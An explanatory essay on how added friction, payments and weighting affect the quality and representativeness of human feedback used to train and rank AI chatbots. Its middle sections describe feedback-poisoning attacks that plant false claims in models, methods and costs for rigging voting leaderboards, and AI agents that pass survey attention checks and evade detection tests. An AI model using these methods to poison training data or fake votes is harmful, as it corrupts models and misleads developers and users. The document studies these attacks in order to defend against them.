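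Requiring people to apply directed the money to poorer people. According to a 2013 draft of *Self-Targeting*, recipient households in the application villages consumed 21% less per person than recipient households in the other villages, and the very poorest were twice as likely to receive the benefit. Only about 60% of the very poorest applied, but the officials' lists had left out even more of them.

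When the researchers moved the registration site further away, applications fell by about the same amount among rich and poor, so the longer trip didn't improve the selection. *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*, another 2013 version of the paper, estimates that waiting times would have to triple, to nine hours or more, to improve it noticeably.

Their explanation is that better-off households expected to fail the test. Suppose the benefit is worth $780 in total, and a poor household has a 40% chance of passing while a richer one has a 5% chance. Applying is then worth $312 on average to the poor household and $39 to the richer one. A trip that both would pay $50 to avoid deters only the richer household. A trip that both would pay $100 to avoid also deters only the richer household, but places a greater burden on the poor one.

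In the United States, a similar burden made targeting worse. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Deshpande and Li studied closures of Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability benefits. After an office closed, the number of disability recipients in the area fell by 16%, while applications fell by only 10%. The closures therefore disproportionately deterred people who would have qualified. The effect was largest for people with little education and people with moderately severe conditions.

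Both programs check applicants, so the check alone can't explain the difference. One reason the results differ is that Indonesia's application replaced a list that had overlooked many poor families, and it gave them a way to come forward. In the United States, people already had to apply, and the closures made a demanding process harder. The closures were therefore more like the longer trip in Indonesia, which didn't improve targeting either. The burdens also differed. Most poor households can manage a walk of a few kilometers, but losing help with paperwork does the most harm to people who struggle with it. Deshpande and Li found that crowding at the remaining offices mattered more than the extra travel.

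The Indonesian application worked because a household that didn't qualify had little to gain from applying. In most feedback channels, an insincere or careless thumbs-up counts as much as any other. For factual errors, a developer could add a check by inviting users to report mistakes such as a wrong date or dose, verifying each report, and telling the user when it had fixed the mistake. People with nothing real to report would have little reason to fill in the form, so it could stay short. This wouldn't work for feedback on the tone of a letter, because there is nothing to verify.

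### Counting effort as care

A developer can also leave the channel as it is and give more weight to responses that took more effort. Facebook, for example, announced in January 2018 that its News Feed would favor posts that started conversations between people. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30.

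Under those weights, a post with 100 likes scores 100 points, while one with 10 likes and 10 long comments scores 310, even if all the comments are angry. Facebook's researchers later found that publishers and political parties were shifting toward outrage because it spread better, and that misinformation and toxic content were especially common among reshared posts. *The Washington Post* reported in 2021 that staff had found similar problems with posts that drew the angry emoji, and that the company eventually cut the emoji's weight to zero.

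Comments took more effort than likes, and the people who wrote them probably cared more. But anger makes that effort feel smaller, and people can care about a post without wanting more like it. The same expressive motive would affect a reward model that counted a written comment as 30 taps. People who comment on a chatbot's answer at least tend to say what was wrong with it, so a developer can read the comment as a complaint, whereas Facebook's score counted an angry comment in the post's favor.

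The case is limited as evidence because Facebook changed many things at once, and its users were writing for an audience that rewards outrage, unlike people filling in a private feedback form. The closest parallel in AI is probably the companion chatbot, where people with strong feelings about a character may write long messages about it without saying much about the quality of its answers.

### Who rates AI systems

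Published figures on feedback to AI systems mostly describe conversations rather than the people in them. Hearts on Meta's chatbot cluster in personal and companionable chats. The Google study of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings covered only software developers, and the survey of ChatGPT users overrepresented young and enthusiastic users. These figures don't show whether older people, experts or people writing in a second language rate less often, or which groups would stop first if rating became harder.

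Requiring a written reason is hardest on people who find writing difficult, just as the disability office closures did the most harm to people who struggled with forms. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users are writing in a second language, and 1% of users in each group rate answers when rating takes one tap. If a required sentence cuts the rate to 0.4% among fluent writers and 0.1% among second-language writers, the second-language group's share of the feedback falls from 20% to about 6%. The developer would hear much less from the people best placed to notice that an answer was full of idioms. Letting users give the reason by voice or in any language would reduce the problem.

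Friction could make experts either more or less likely than other users to keep giving feedback. A pharmacist can spot a wrong dose at a glance and explain it in five words, so giving a required reason takes them less effort than it takes most people. But experts may be busier, and a ten-second wait could put them off while a bored user sits through it. If both are true, a developer that wants to keep its experts should ask for a reason and drop the delay.

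Companies that run chatbots could learn much of this from their own records, which typically include the language of each conversation, the type of device and how often the person uses the product. Age and expertise are harder to determine because many users never state them, and guesses based on conversations may be least accurate for people who write very little.

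## Strategic raters, coordinated voting and automated feedback

Most people who stop rating when it becomes harder are sincere. Strategic raters, who misreport their judgments to move the result, may be the last to leave, because a company promoting its own model can gain far more from a vote than someone who only wants to be helpful. But friction can also keep one person from voting ten thousand times. The outcome depends largely on whether the friction applies to each vote or to each account.

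### What a few hundred votes can do

Someone who can only type prompts and vote on answers may still be able to change what a language model says to everyone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on small open models. A user can word a prompt so that the model sometimes gives a false answer, and give that answer a thumbs-up when it appears.

In one test, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. Those 200 were about an imaginary animal, and the rest were ordinary feedback. The model chose a false description of the animal on 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 65% afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer checking only overall quality could easily miss the attack.

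Extra honest feedback gave little protection. In a test with false financial news, 100 bad examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% with no bad examples. The ordinary examples were about other subjects and didn't counteract the bad ones. The number of bad examples mattered much more than their share of the total.

The attack was much weaker when the researchers asked open questions. Even when half of 10,000 examples came from the attacker, only 16% of the model's answers contained the false claim. Computer code was an exception, since after the usual 200 bad examples, 60% of the programs the model wrote had the security flaw the attacker wanted, perhaps because the model could already write code that way. Commercial models are far larger, and their developers may filter feedback in ways Hillel and colleagues couldn't test.

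Public rankings are also vulnerable to manipulation. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated three kinds on about 100,000 real Arena votes covering 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 dishonest votes moved a model up by as many as 20 places. Some of those votes were on pairs that didn't include the favored model, since it also rises when its closest rivals lose. Choosing prompts that suited the favored model moved it up by as many as 15 places, as did entering copies of models it usually beats. Combining prompts with copies moved one model up 45 places, but only nine models rose by more than ten.

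Only the first of these methods needs insincere votes. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, its supporters can ask every question in Hungarian and vote honestly. Friction might reduce the number of these votes, but they contain nothing false to detect. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. Friction for voters does nothing about copies, which come from whoever submits models.

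Honest votes protect a ranking better than they protected the model in the first study, because the number of dishonest votes an attacker needs to shift the ranking grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes.

### The price of an attack

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but this is a weak defense. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that a simple program could recognize most models from their answers with more than 95% accuracy. They worked with Arena's developers, ran the attack only in simulation, and wrote its cost as

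⌈N/m⌉ × (price per account) + N × (price per action) + fixed cost

Here N is the number of actions the attack takes and m is the most that one account can take without being blocked or noticed. The brackets mean rounding up, because nobody can buy half an account. The fixed cost is for building the program that recognizes the model, which the researchers put at $440. Without any defenses, the other two terms are close to zero and the whole attack costs about $440. (Arena has always had some defenses, and it told the researchers that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking.)

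An action can be a vote or a skipped comparison. The site picks the models at random, so the attacker spends most of the time waiting for the right model to appear. In the simulation, moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 votes but about 45,000 comparisons.

To compare different kinds of friction, suppose a fake account costs $2, the site can limit each account to 50 comparisons a month, and the attacker wants to finish within a month. A sincere visitor votes 20 times in that month and already has an email address to log in with.

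| Friction | Cost to the attacker | Cost to a sincere visitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | $440 | Nothing |
| Login, no limit | $442 | A few seconds |
| Limit, no login | $440 | Nothing |
| Login and limit | $2,240 | A few seconds |
| 10 cents per vote | $510 | $2 |
| $2.59 per vote | $2,243 | $52 |

Neither a login nor a vote limit does much alone, because one account can cast all the votes if there is no limit, and people can return as new visitors for free if there is no login. Together they force the attacker to buy 900 accounts for $1,800, while a sincere visitor needs only the one they already have. A charge per vote would apply to both, and it would have to be about $2.59 to add as much to the attacker's bill. Hardly any sincere visitor would pay that.

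Charging per vote is especially inefficient here because the attacker votes on only one comparison in 65. A charge of 4 cents on every comparison, voted on or not, would also add $1,800 to the attacker's costs. Fleisig and colleagues recommend a similar non-monetary measure, stopping people from viewing many comparisons without voting.

A patient attacker can get around a monthly limit by spreading the same attack over a year. This takes only 75 accounts, or $150, though the model may be out of date by then. A tighter limit would raise the price again but also affect more sincere users. Huang and colleagues mention setting it at the median user's activity, which would restrict the more active half of users.

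They also suggest rejecting prompts that someone has used before, or giving them less weight. The attacker would then have to prepare a new way of recognizing the model for every prompt, at about $2.20 each, so 45,000 comparisons would cost about $99,000. People who type their own questions would barely notice the rule. But it works poorly against a company promoting its own model, because the company can keep a record of the model's answers or mark them in a way only it can detect.

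Requiring a login also has a less visible drawback. The researchers warn that people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. The wikis that began to require accounts lost many good contributions along with the bad ones. Someone who would ask an anonymous site about a medical problem may not ask it after logging in with a work email address. The ranking would then be a poorer measure of how well models answer such questions, even if every remaining vote were honest.

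### When friction helps the manipulator

If first place is worth $100,000 to a company in publicity and sales, then after the fixed cost it could pay up to $143 for each of the 696 votes and still profit. Sincere voters gain almost nothing from voting, so a charge would drive them all away long before it was high enough to stop the company.

Raising the charge per vote can even make the attack cheaper. In a hypothetical new ranking that gets a million sincere votes when voting is free, an attacker needs votes equal to 2% of the sincere votes to move a model up two or three places. If a charge of 1 cent halves the sincere votes, the attacker needs 10,000 votes and pays $100. If a charge of 10 cents leaves only 20,000 sincere votes, the attacker needs 400 and pays $40.

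If V(c) is the number of sincere votes left at a charge of c, the attacker's bill for votes is

0.02 × c × V(c)

and c × V(c) is the amount the site would collect from sincere voters. Raising the charge therefore protects the ranking only for as long as it would also bring in more money from them. Few people would pay anything to rate a chatbot, so a site would probably reach that point quickly.

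Friction on accounts avoids most of this problem, but a cost of $2 per account won't deter a company that stands to gain $100,000. If the company needs 900 accounts, each would have to cost more than about $110. Requiring an email address won't raise the cost that far, though checking identity documents might. Even then, 900 real supporters could each use their own account and stay within the limit. Huang and colleagues accept that nobody can fully stop an attacker rich enough to hire real people.

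Sites can also look for suspicious voting patterns. One method compares each person's votes with what most people prefer. In tests, it caught attackers who voted at random on pairs that didn't include the model they favored, but it missed those who followed the public ranking on those pairs. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed the copying, but it also gave everyone else a less accurate ranking.

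Losing sincere raters matters less for a developer that trains on votes, as in the study of false claims, because their votes gave little protection. The best defense in this case is probably to limit how many votes each account can contribute. At five votes a week, a person with one account would need 20 weeks to supply 100 bad examples. The developer could apply the limit when it selects training data, so that sincere users could rate as often as they liked without noticing it.

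### Removing the reason to lie

Friction makes lying take more effort. A developer could instead combine the feedback so that raters gain nothing by lying. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out what the developer would give up by doing this. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can ever get a better result by misreporting.

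Ordinary methods fail this test. In a version of one of their examples, one rater cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Style A offers 0.5 units of each, while style B offers 0.75 units of brevity and no warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, their apparent score for A falls from 0.5 to 0. A's total drops to 0.5, and B wins. The first rater gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets nothing. A delay wouldn't have prevented this, because giving a false rating takes no longer than giving an honest one.

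The researchers prove that with k raters, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the greatest possible total benefit, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof uses a classic theorem from voting theory, which leaves essentially two kinds of rule that nobody can manipulate. The developer can always follow the same rater, ignoring what everyone else wants, or always choose between the same two options, however good the others are.

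With stronger assumptions, they found a method that is nearly strategyproof. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each quality, such as warmth. Suppose five raters want warmth levels of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The mean and the median are both 5. If the last rater claims to want 100, the mean rises to 23.2 but the median stays at 5. As each rater judges more pairs, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks toward zero. The method assumes that the developer can adjust each quality independently, which wasn't true of styles A and B.

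The median also discards much of what friction was supposed to reveal about preference intensity. If 10 of 100 raters urgently need allergy warnings and the other 90 don't care, the median rater doesn't care. The method needs many judgments from each rater, but most chatbot users leave very few. A person with 60 accounts would count as 60 raters, so the developer would still have to limit accounts per person.

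### Paying annotators to be careful

A developer can reward paid annotators for effort instead of adding friction. One way is to pay a bonus when two annotators agree, as Whitfill and Slocum did with the labelers who put dollar amounts on better answers.

Suppose an annotator who reads carefully picks the better of two answers 80% of the time. Two careful annotators then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, while someone who flips a coin agrees with a careful annotator on 50%. If annotators earn a bonus for agreeing with a careful annotator, reading carefully raises their chance of earning it by 18 percentage points. An annotator who would want 36 cents for the extra effort would need a bonus of more than $2 to make careful reading worthwhile.

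But the annotators could also agree every time without reading anything, by always picking the answer on the left. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose a payment scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement and list three properties that such schemes should have. One of them, "uninformed equilibrium incompatibility," seems meant to rule out such agreement. They hoped to prove that their scheme has all three but had not yet done so.

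Paying for agreement is also unfair to people with unusual tastes, who lose money by being honest, so it is better suited to questions of fact. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical in real applications, and most chatbot users aren't paid. Any payment for effort also gives people a reason to have AI do the work for them.

### When AI writes the reason

The reasons that raters must give were supposed to be believable because writing them takes effort. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) shows what can happen when AI removes most of that effort, using the example of a professor who recommends students to an employer. Half the students are strong and half are typical. The professor gains 10 if the employer hires a strong student and 6 if it hires a typical one, but the effort of writing a strong letter reduces the professor's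 payoff by 4.

If the employer hired everyone with a strong letter, the professor would write one for every student and the letters would mean nothing. In the informative outcome, the employer hires only a fraction p of the students with strong letters, low enough that writing one for a typical student just breaks even:

6p = 4, which means p = 2/3.

If AI cuts the effort of writing a strong letter from 4 to 1, the condition becomes 6p = 1 and p falls to 1/6. Strong students now get hired a quarter as often, and the professor's average gain drops from 4/3 to 1/3 even though the letters are easier to write. The professor would benefit from proving that they hadn't used AI, but has no way to do so. Likewise, a user who writes their own reason for a thumbs-down would benefit from proving that they wrote it themselves, but can't.

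Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, are less pessimistic about AI that isn't free. In their model, workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Less able workers buy some of what they submit, so more able workers have to submit more to stay ahead of them. Employers can still tell the workers apart, but unless AI is very cheap, the most able work harder than they would without it. If the output has no value except as a signal, as with an exam essay, no worker gains, and any benefit goes to the companies selling AI.

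Required reasons are like the exam essay because nobody would write one for its own sake. If the same logic applies, users who care might have to write a page where a sentence used to be enough, and the developer would learn no more than before. The model also assumes that everyone is equally good at using AI. As the price of AI approaches zero, people no longer gain an advantage by standing out, so they stop making the effort.

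Real job applications have followed much of this pattern. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for jobs and send a short proposal. Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26. Tailored proposals took more time to write and predicted who would complete the job. After language models became common, employers valued tailored proposals much less, and they no longer predicted completion. In a simulation where proposals carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

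Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when the same site introduced a tool that writes cover letters with one click. The correlation between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer got in touch fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that workers wrote without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which letters were written with it. Employers began to rely more on workers' past ratings, which are harder to fake but put newcomers at a disadvantage.

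A chatbot developer could similarly give more weight to raters with a long record. A manipulator would then need months to build up each account and would lose that work if caught. But the developer would learn less from new users, who may be the best judges of what is confusing.

Paid annotators already use AI for writing tasks. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky et al., 2023) estimated that about 30% of crowd workers used a language model when summarizing a text. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but similar to one another, which makes it harder to learn how people differ. More recently, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reported a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied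 or pasted on a page with an open question. Some of them may have been moving their own text, so this isn't a direct measure of AI use.

### AI agents that answer surveys

AI can also do the entire rating task. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that filled in surveys as an invented person with a given age, income and education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions designed to catch people who aren't reading. It also imitated human reading speeds and typing mistakes, and Westwood could tell it to push a poll's results in a chosen direction. The program ran on o4-mini, which is now well out of date.

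It is less clear how many such programs are already answering surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on people they had met in person and on AI agents, and kept the five that best told them apart. The most effective test was based on typing, since agents tend to type too fast or too evenly. On seven online platforms, between 6% (Prolific) and 41% (Mechanical Turk) of respondents failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person.

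These percentages include some real people who pasted text or looked up answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific that found far fewer AI responses. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. But it used participants with high approval ratings, and Westwood points out that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outsiders test its detection tool. Both studies suggest that AI agents are still uncommon on well-run panels. A public thumbs button doesn't have a panel's enrollment checks, so these low rates may not apply there.

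In the most worrying result from Zhang and colleagues, an agent was never caught when its designer knew all five tests and could practice on them, though the designer tried to evade only four. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. The researchers conclude that nobody could make money this way.

That is reassuring about people who fill in surveys for the pay, but a strategic rater doesn't need the $1 payment. At $6.23 each, 700 undetected responses would cost about $4,400, which a company or a political campaign could easily afford. The price will probably fall as AI gets cheaper.

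### What still costs something

Friction that takes time or attention does little to stop AI agents, because one person can run many of them at once and they don't quit when a task is tedious.

| Friction | Burden on a sincere user | Burden on someone running AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-second delay | Ten seconds for every rating | Almost none |
| Written reason | Perhaps a minute | Almost none |
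| Attention check | A few seconds and some annoyance | Almost none |
| Charge per vote | The charge | The same charge for every vote |
| Identity check | One check and some loss of privacy | A separate identity for every account |
| Five votes a week | None for most people | Another account for every five weekly votes |

The first three now burden people more than machines. A developer that adds a delay to a channel with many AI agents may lose a large share of its human raters but keep all the agents. Detection tests based on typing or hidden instructions still catch most agents, but Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests often, since designers can prepare their agents for any test they know about.

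Charging for votes deters people who want to cast very many votes for a small gain, but sincere users stop paying first. Identity checks and vote limits are more promising, as long as a developer uses them together. On the platforms where few respondents failed the tests, enrollment procedures seemed to make it hard to launch many agents at once.

An identity check doesn't prove that the verified person did the rating, because someone can verify their identity and then let an AI agent use the account. But if each account is limited to five votes a week, an agent gets no more votes than a person would, so the developer doesn't have to work out which one is voting.

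Requiring identity documents would deter some sincere users from rating a chatbot, particularly those who use it for private matters. A developer could let everyone use the thumbs button but train only on ratings from verified accounts, using the rest only to spot problems. It would then have to check whether people willing to verify their identity want the same things as people who aren't.

Writing down their reasons can still help raters think, and a developer can still check a reported factual error whether a person or a program wrote the report. But if a complaint says that an answer felt cold, the developer can no longer take the complaint's length as a sign that someone cared, because a program may have written it.

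## Setting, testing and correcting the level of friction

A developer that already limits each person to one account still has to decide whether to add a delay or require people to give a reason for their answers. Either would probably remove some careless answers, but it may also make the respondents less representative. The developer can calculate how much of this distortion is worth accepting.

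### Careless answers or missing raters

Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B. A one-tap channel collects 10,000 responses, but 40% of them are random, so the share for A is

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 56%.

A second channel requires a written reason. Only 5% of its 1,000 responses are random, but A's supporters respond at two-thirds the rate of B's, perhaps because it is easier to say what is good about B. For every 40 sincere votes for B there are 60 × 2/3 = 40 for A, so the channel shows 50% support for A.

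Bias is the difference between the truth and what a channel would show on average. Sampling error is how far luck typically moves the result, and for a share p among n responses it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The two combine as

total error = √(bias² + sampling error²).

The table gives all three in percentage points. It also shows how the costly channel would do if A's supporters responded at other rates.

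| Channel | Response rate of A's supporters relative to B's | Share for A | Bias | Sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tap | 100% | 56.0% | −4.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Written reason | 67% | 50.0% | −10.0 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| Written reason | 87% | 56.3% | −3.7 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Written reason | 100% | 59.5% | −0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Written reason | 121% | 63.8% | +3.8 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The high-friction channel has the smaller total error only if A's supporters respond at about 87% to 121% of the rate of B's. Above 121%, it exaggerates A's lead by more than the random taps shrink it. Collecting votes for longer wouldn't help much, because if A's supporters responded at 67% of the rate of B's, the channel would still show 50% support for A after a million responses.

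Friction also helps only when the problem it addresses is serious. If only 10% of the taps were random, the one-tap channel's total error would be 1.1 points. The high-friction channel would do worse at any relative rate, because its sampling error alone is about 1.5 points.

Selection can reverse a majority, while evenly random answers can only shrink it. Here, the majority would reverse if A's supporters responded at less than two-thirds of the rate of B's.

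A developer may even be able to correct for random answers without friction. If it shows the same pair again and the random raters choose afresh, half of them will switch. A switching rate of 20% therefore suggests that 40% of the answers were random, and the developer can work backwards:

(56% − 0.4 × 50%) / 0.6 = 60%.

This calculation is only approximate, because sincere people sometimes change their minds and careless people sometimes remember what they tapped. The effect of selection can't be calculated this way, because the votes contain no information about the people who didn't vote.

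### Assigning friction at random

The developer can measure what friction does in a real channel by randomly assigning users to different versions. One group might get a plain button, another a three-second delay, a third a ten-second delay, and a fourth a button that requires them to give a reason. Each user should keep the same version throughout, because otherwise people may save their feedback for when it is easy to give.

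The developer should also record which votes came from the same person, under a pseudonym if necessary. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that nobody can learn a population's average preference from anonymous comparisons when people want different things. In one of its examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Standard training favors medium summaries, although long and short ones both have a higher average value. Even two votes from each rater allow a partial correction.

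A developer can start by comparing response rates across groups, such as phone users or people writing in a second language. If requiring users to give a reason halves responses on computers but cuts them by 80% on phones, the developer learns early that it is losing a larger share of phone users. Equal drops are less informative, because within every group, people who prefer answer A may still be dropping out faster than those who prefer B, and the logs don't record the preferences of users who didn't respond.

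Comparing the votes themselves across versions is more informative. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) compared survey answers this way, but varied payments instead of friction. In 2020 Norway's statistics agency invited a random sample of adults to an online survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. It randomly varied their chance of winning a $110 gift card for taking part, from 0% to 10%. About 46% of those with no chance of a prize took part, compared with 52% of those with the best chances.

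The groups gave different answers, which they would not have done if the people who took part had been typical. Among participants offered no prize, 7.5% had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those with the best chances of winning. Compared with official records for the whole population, participants' earnings before the lockdown were 18% too high in the group offered no prize and 30% too high in the group with the best chances, so the higher response rate came with more bias.

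The same comparison is harder to interpret with friction, because a required reason can change people's judgments as well as who responds.

A second random step can separate friction's effect on who rates from its effect on how they rate. In one version, the developer tells everyone that a rating needs a written reason, then lets a random half of those who start to rate submit without one. Both halves were willing to write a reason, so any difference between them comes from writing it. If the share choosing A is 56% with the plain button, 50% among the people excused and 52% among those who wrote, the change in who rated lowered the share by 6 points and writing a reason raised it by 2. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 5,000 responses in each half. The comparison fails if many people give up while writing, or if people learn that the reason is often optional.

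A few days later, the developer can show some raters from every version the same pair again, with the answers in the opposite order and no friction. If 20% of raters from the plain version switch to the other answer, but only 3% from the version with reasons do, friction has made the votes more consistent. This doesn't make the votes more representative, since a small group of like-minded enthusiasts would also be very consistent.

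Finally, the developer can train a separate reward model on each version's votes and compare the models. It should first use the same number of votes from each version, to compare their quality, and then all of each version's votes, to see whether better votes make up for having fewer. The test data has to come from outside the channel, for the same reason that OpenAI's live trial was a poor check on its sycophantic update.

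In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) show that testing a reward model on data from the same source as its training data can be misleading. They trained reward models on which answer people preferred and on a ranking of how strong each preference was. One version got random rankings, which contain no information about strength, yet it beat their standard model on unused comparisons from the same dataset. It had no such advantage on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. For a chatbot, good outside data would include users' verdicts a week later, verified mistakes, and answers from people who hadn't responded at first.

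### Asking the people who stayed silent

Statisticians have long used a method to correct for nonresponse. In 1946 Hansen and Hurwitz proposed collecting the answers a survey can get cheaply, then putting more effort into reaching a random sample of the people who didn't respond. *Sample Designs and Estimators for Multimode Surveys with Face-to-Face Data Collection* (2023) gives the American Community Survey as a well-known example. That survey first asks households to respond online or by mail, then sends interviewers to some of those that don't.

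Suppose the developer offered the version with a required reason to 100,000 users, so the 1,000 responses are a response rate of 1%. It picks 400 of the 99,000 silent users at random and pays each of them $5 to compare the same two answers. If all 400 respond sincerely, about 60% will choose A. The estimate for everyone is then

0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 60% ≈ 60%

with a sampling error of 2.4 points. For $2,000, the developer has a better estimate than 10,000 free taps gave it.

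The 1,000 original votes hardly affect this estimate, because they represent only 1% of users. But they are useful for measuring the selection effect. Dividing the odds of A among responders by the odds among everyone gives the relative response rate of A's supporters:

(50/50) / (60/40) = 0.67.

Given the sampling error in both numbers, the true rate is probably between 0.52 and 0.85. Even the top of that range is below the 0.87 required for the high-friction channel, so the developer can reject this level of friction after 400 paid answers.

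A reward model needs votes on many thousands of different pairs, and paying 400 people to judge each one would be too expensive. The developer can instead spread the follow-up across many pairs of one type, such as recipes or refusals, and estimate the typical selection effect for that type. After doing this for each version in the trial, the developer can fill in the table of errors with measured values and choose the version with the smallest total error. If two versions have similar totals, the one that takes users less effort is better.

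The weak point is the assumption that all 400 respond. If only 240 do, and 60% of them choose A, the share among all 400 could be from 36% to 76%, depending on which option the other 160 prefer. Even with home visits by interviewers, the American Community Survey doesn't reach everyone.

A developer should use both payments and reminders to reach people who wouldn't otherwise respond, because using only one would miss part of the population. In the Norwegian survey, people who took part only for a better chance of a prize had earned more before the lockdown than people who needed no prize. People who took part only after a later reminder had earned less than those who responded sooner.

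### Correcting the votes afterwards

Once a developer knows who is missing, it can try to adjust the votes. The most common method weights each vote by one divided by the voter's probability of responding. If 0.5% of phone users and 2% of computer users respond, each phone vote counts for 200 phone users and each computer vote for 50 computer users.

TikTok uses this method for the short surveys it shows between videos, as Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe in *USM*. One model predicts how a user would answer a survey, such as whether they would call a video inappropriate. A second model predicts whether the user would submit an answer, based partly on how many surveys they have submitted before. The first model then gives more weight to answers from people who rarely respond. After TikTok launched the survey model, reports of videos fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These figures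 are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the weights contributed.

Weighting works only if people with the same characteristics are equally likely to respond whatever their opinion. For example, phone users who vote have to want the same things as phone users who don't. This wasn't true in the Norwegian survey for people of the same age, gender, schooling and immigration status. Among participants with the best chance of a prize, the share who had lost their jobs was 2.1 percentage points too high before weighting on these characteristics and 4.6 points too high afterwards.

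The assumption is especially doubtful for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because disappointment may be what makes someone respond. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this using a public dataset of chatbot answers, 62% of which counted as good. They divided the answers into 18 topics and made users with a bad answer up to ten times as likely to respond as users with a good one. Of the resulting ratings, 26% were thumbs-up. Weighting by each topic's response rate raised that share only to 38%, because unhappy users responded more within every topic.

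A statistical model came closer, at 55%. It started from the rough assumptions that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. Its margin of error was wide, from 38% to 72%, but included the true figure in all 50 repeats of the simulation.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the assumptions were close to the numbers used in the simulation. When the researchers made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to respond, the model was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the plain average. Feedback counts also don't show how much likelier dissatisfied users are to respond, although the researchers say developers can read the necessary facts off any feedback channel. A chatbot that gets three thumbs-downs for every thumbs-up might satisfy 62% of its users, if the others are five times as likely to respond, or only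 25%, if everyone is equally likely to respond. The developer would need to follow up with silent users to find out which.

**Selection models** use the random assignment of friction to estimate what silent users think. If 10% of users respond to a plain button but only 1% respond when a reason is required, the 1% are the users most willing to respond. Comparing the two groups shows how opinion changes as willingness to respond falls, and the developer extends that trend to the 90% who didn't respond.

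The simplest version assumes that the share for A changes in a straight line as the response rate rises. In the worked example, it goes from 50% at a response rate of 1% to 56% at 10%, or 6 points for every 9. At 100%, it would be

50% + 6% × (99/9) = 116%

which is impossible. More careful models use curves that can't go above 100%, but they still have to guess about most users from a few unusually willing ones. Here the trend is also misleading because part of the difference between the versions comes from random taps.

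Dutz and colleagues tested such models against the official records, which showed that 57% of Norwegian adults were employed before the lockdown. A straight-line model estimated 77%, and the standard model, which James Heckman developed in the 1970s, estimated 83%. The researchers think the models failed because they treat all nonparticipants as alike. Nonparticipants included people who had seen the invitation and declined and people who had probably never seen it, and these two groups differed from participants in opposite ways.

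Chatbot users probably split the same way, into people who ignore the feedback button and people who have never noticed it. A developer could at least record whether the button was visible on the screen. A new model from Dutz and colleagues, which treats the two groups separately, came closer to the truth than the older models did. But they designed it after seeing where the older models went wrong on this survey, so it needs testing on another survey.

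Selection models also need versions whose response rates actually differ. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) reports that randomly varying four features of a survey, including its title and whether people got a postcard in advance, had no clear effect on response. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) reports that payments and reminders together raised the response rate in a survey of researchers from 1.9% to about 4.5%. Friction will often have a larger effect, so a trial of it would meet at least this requirement.

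The correction may make little difference. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs et al., 2026) applied a selection model to an American election survey and found that it changed the results substantially for a few attitudes but hardly at all for most. For a chatbot, correction is probably needed on questions where people's preferences are related to how much they want to be heard, such as how a companion character should behave.

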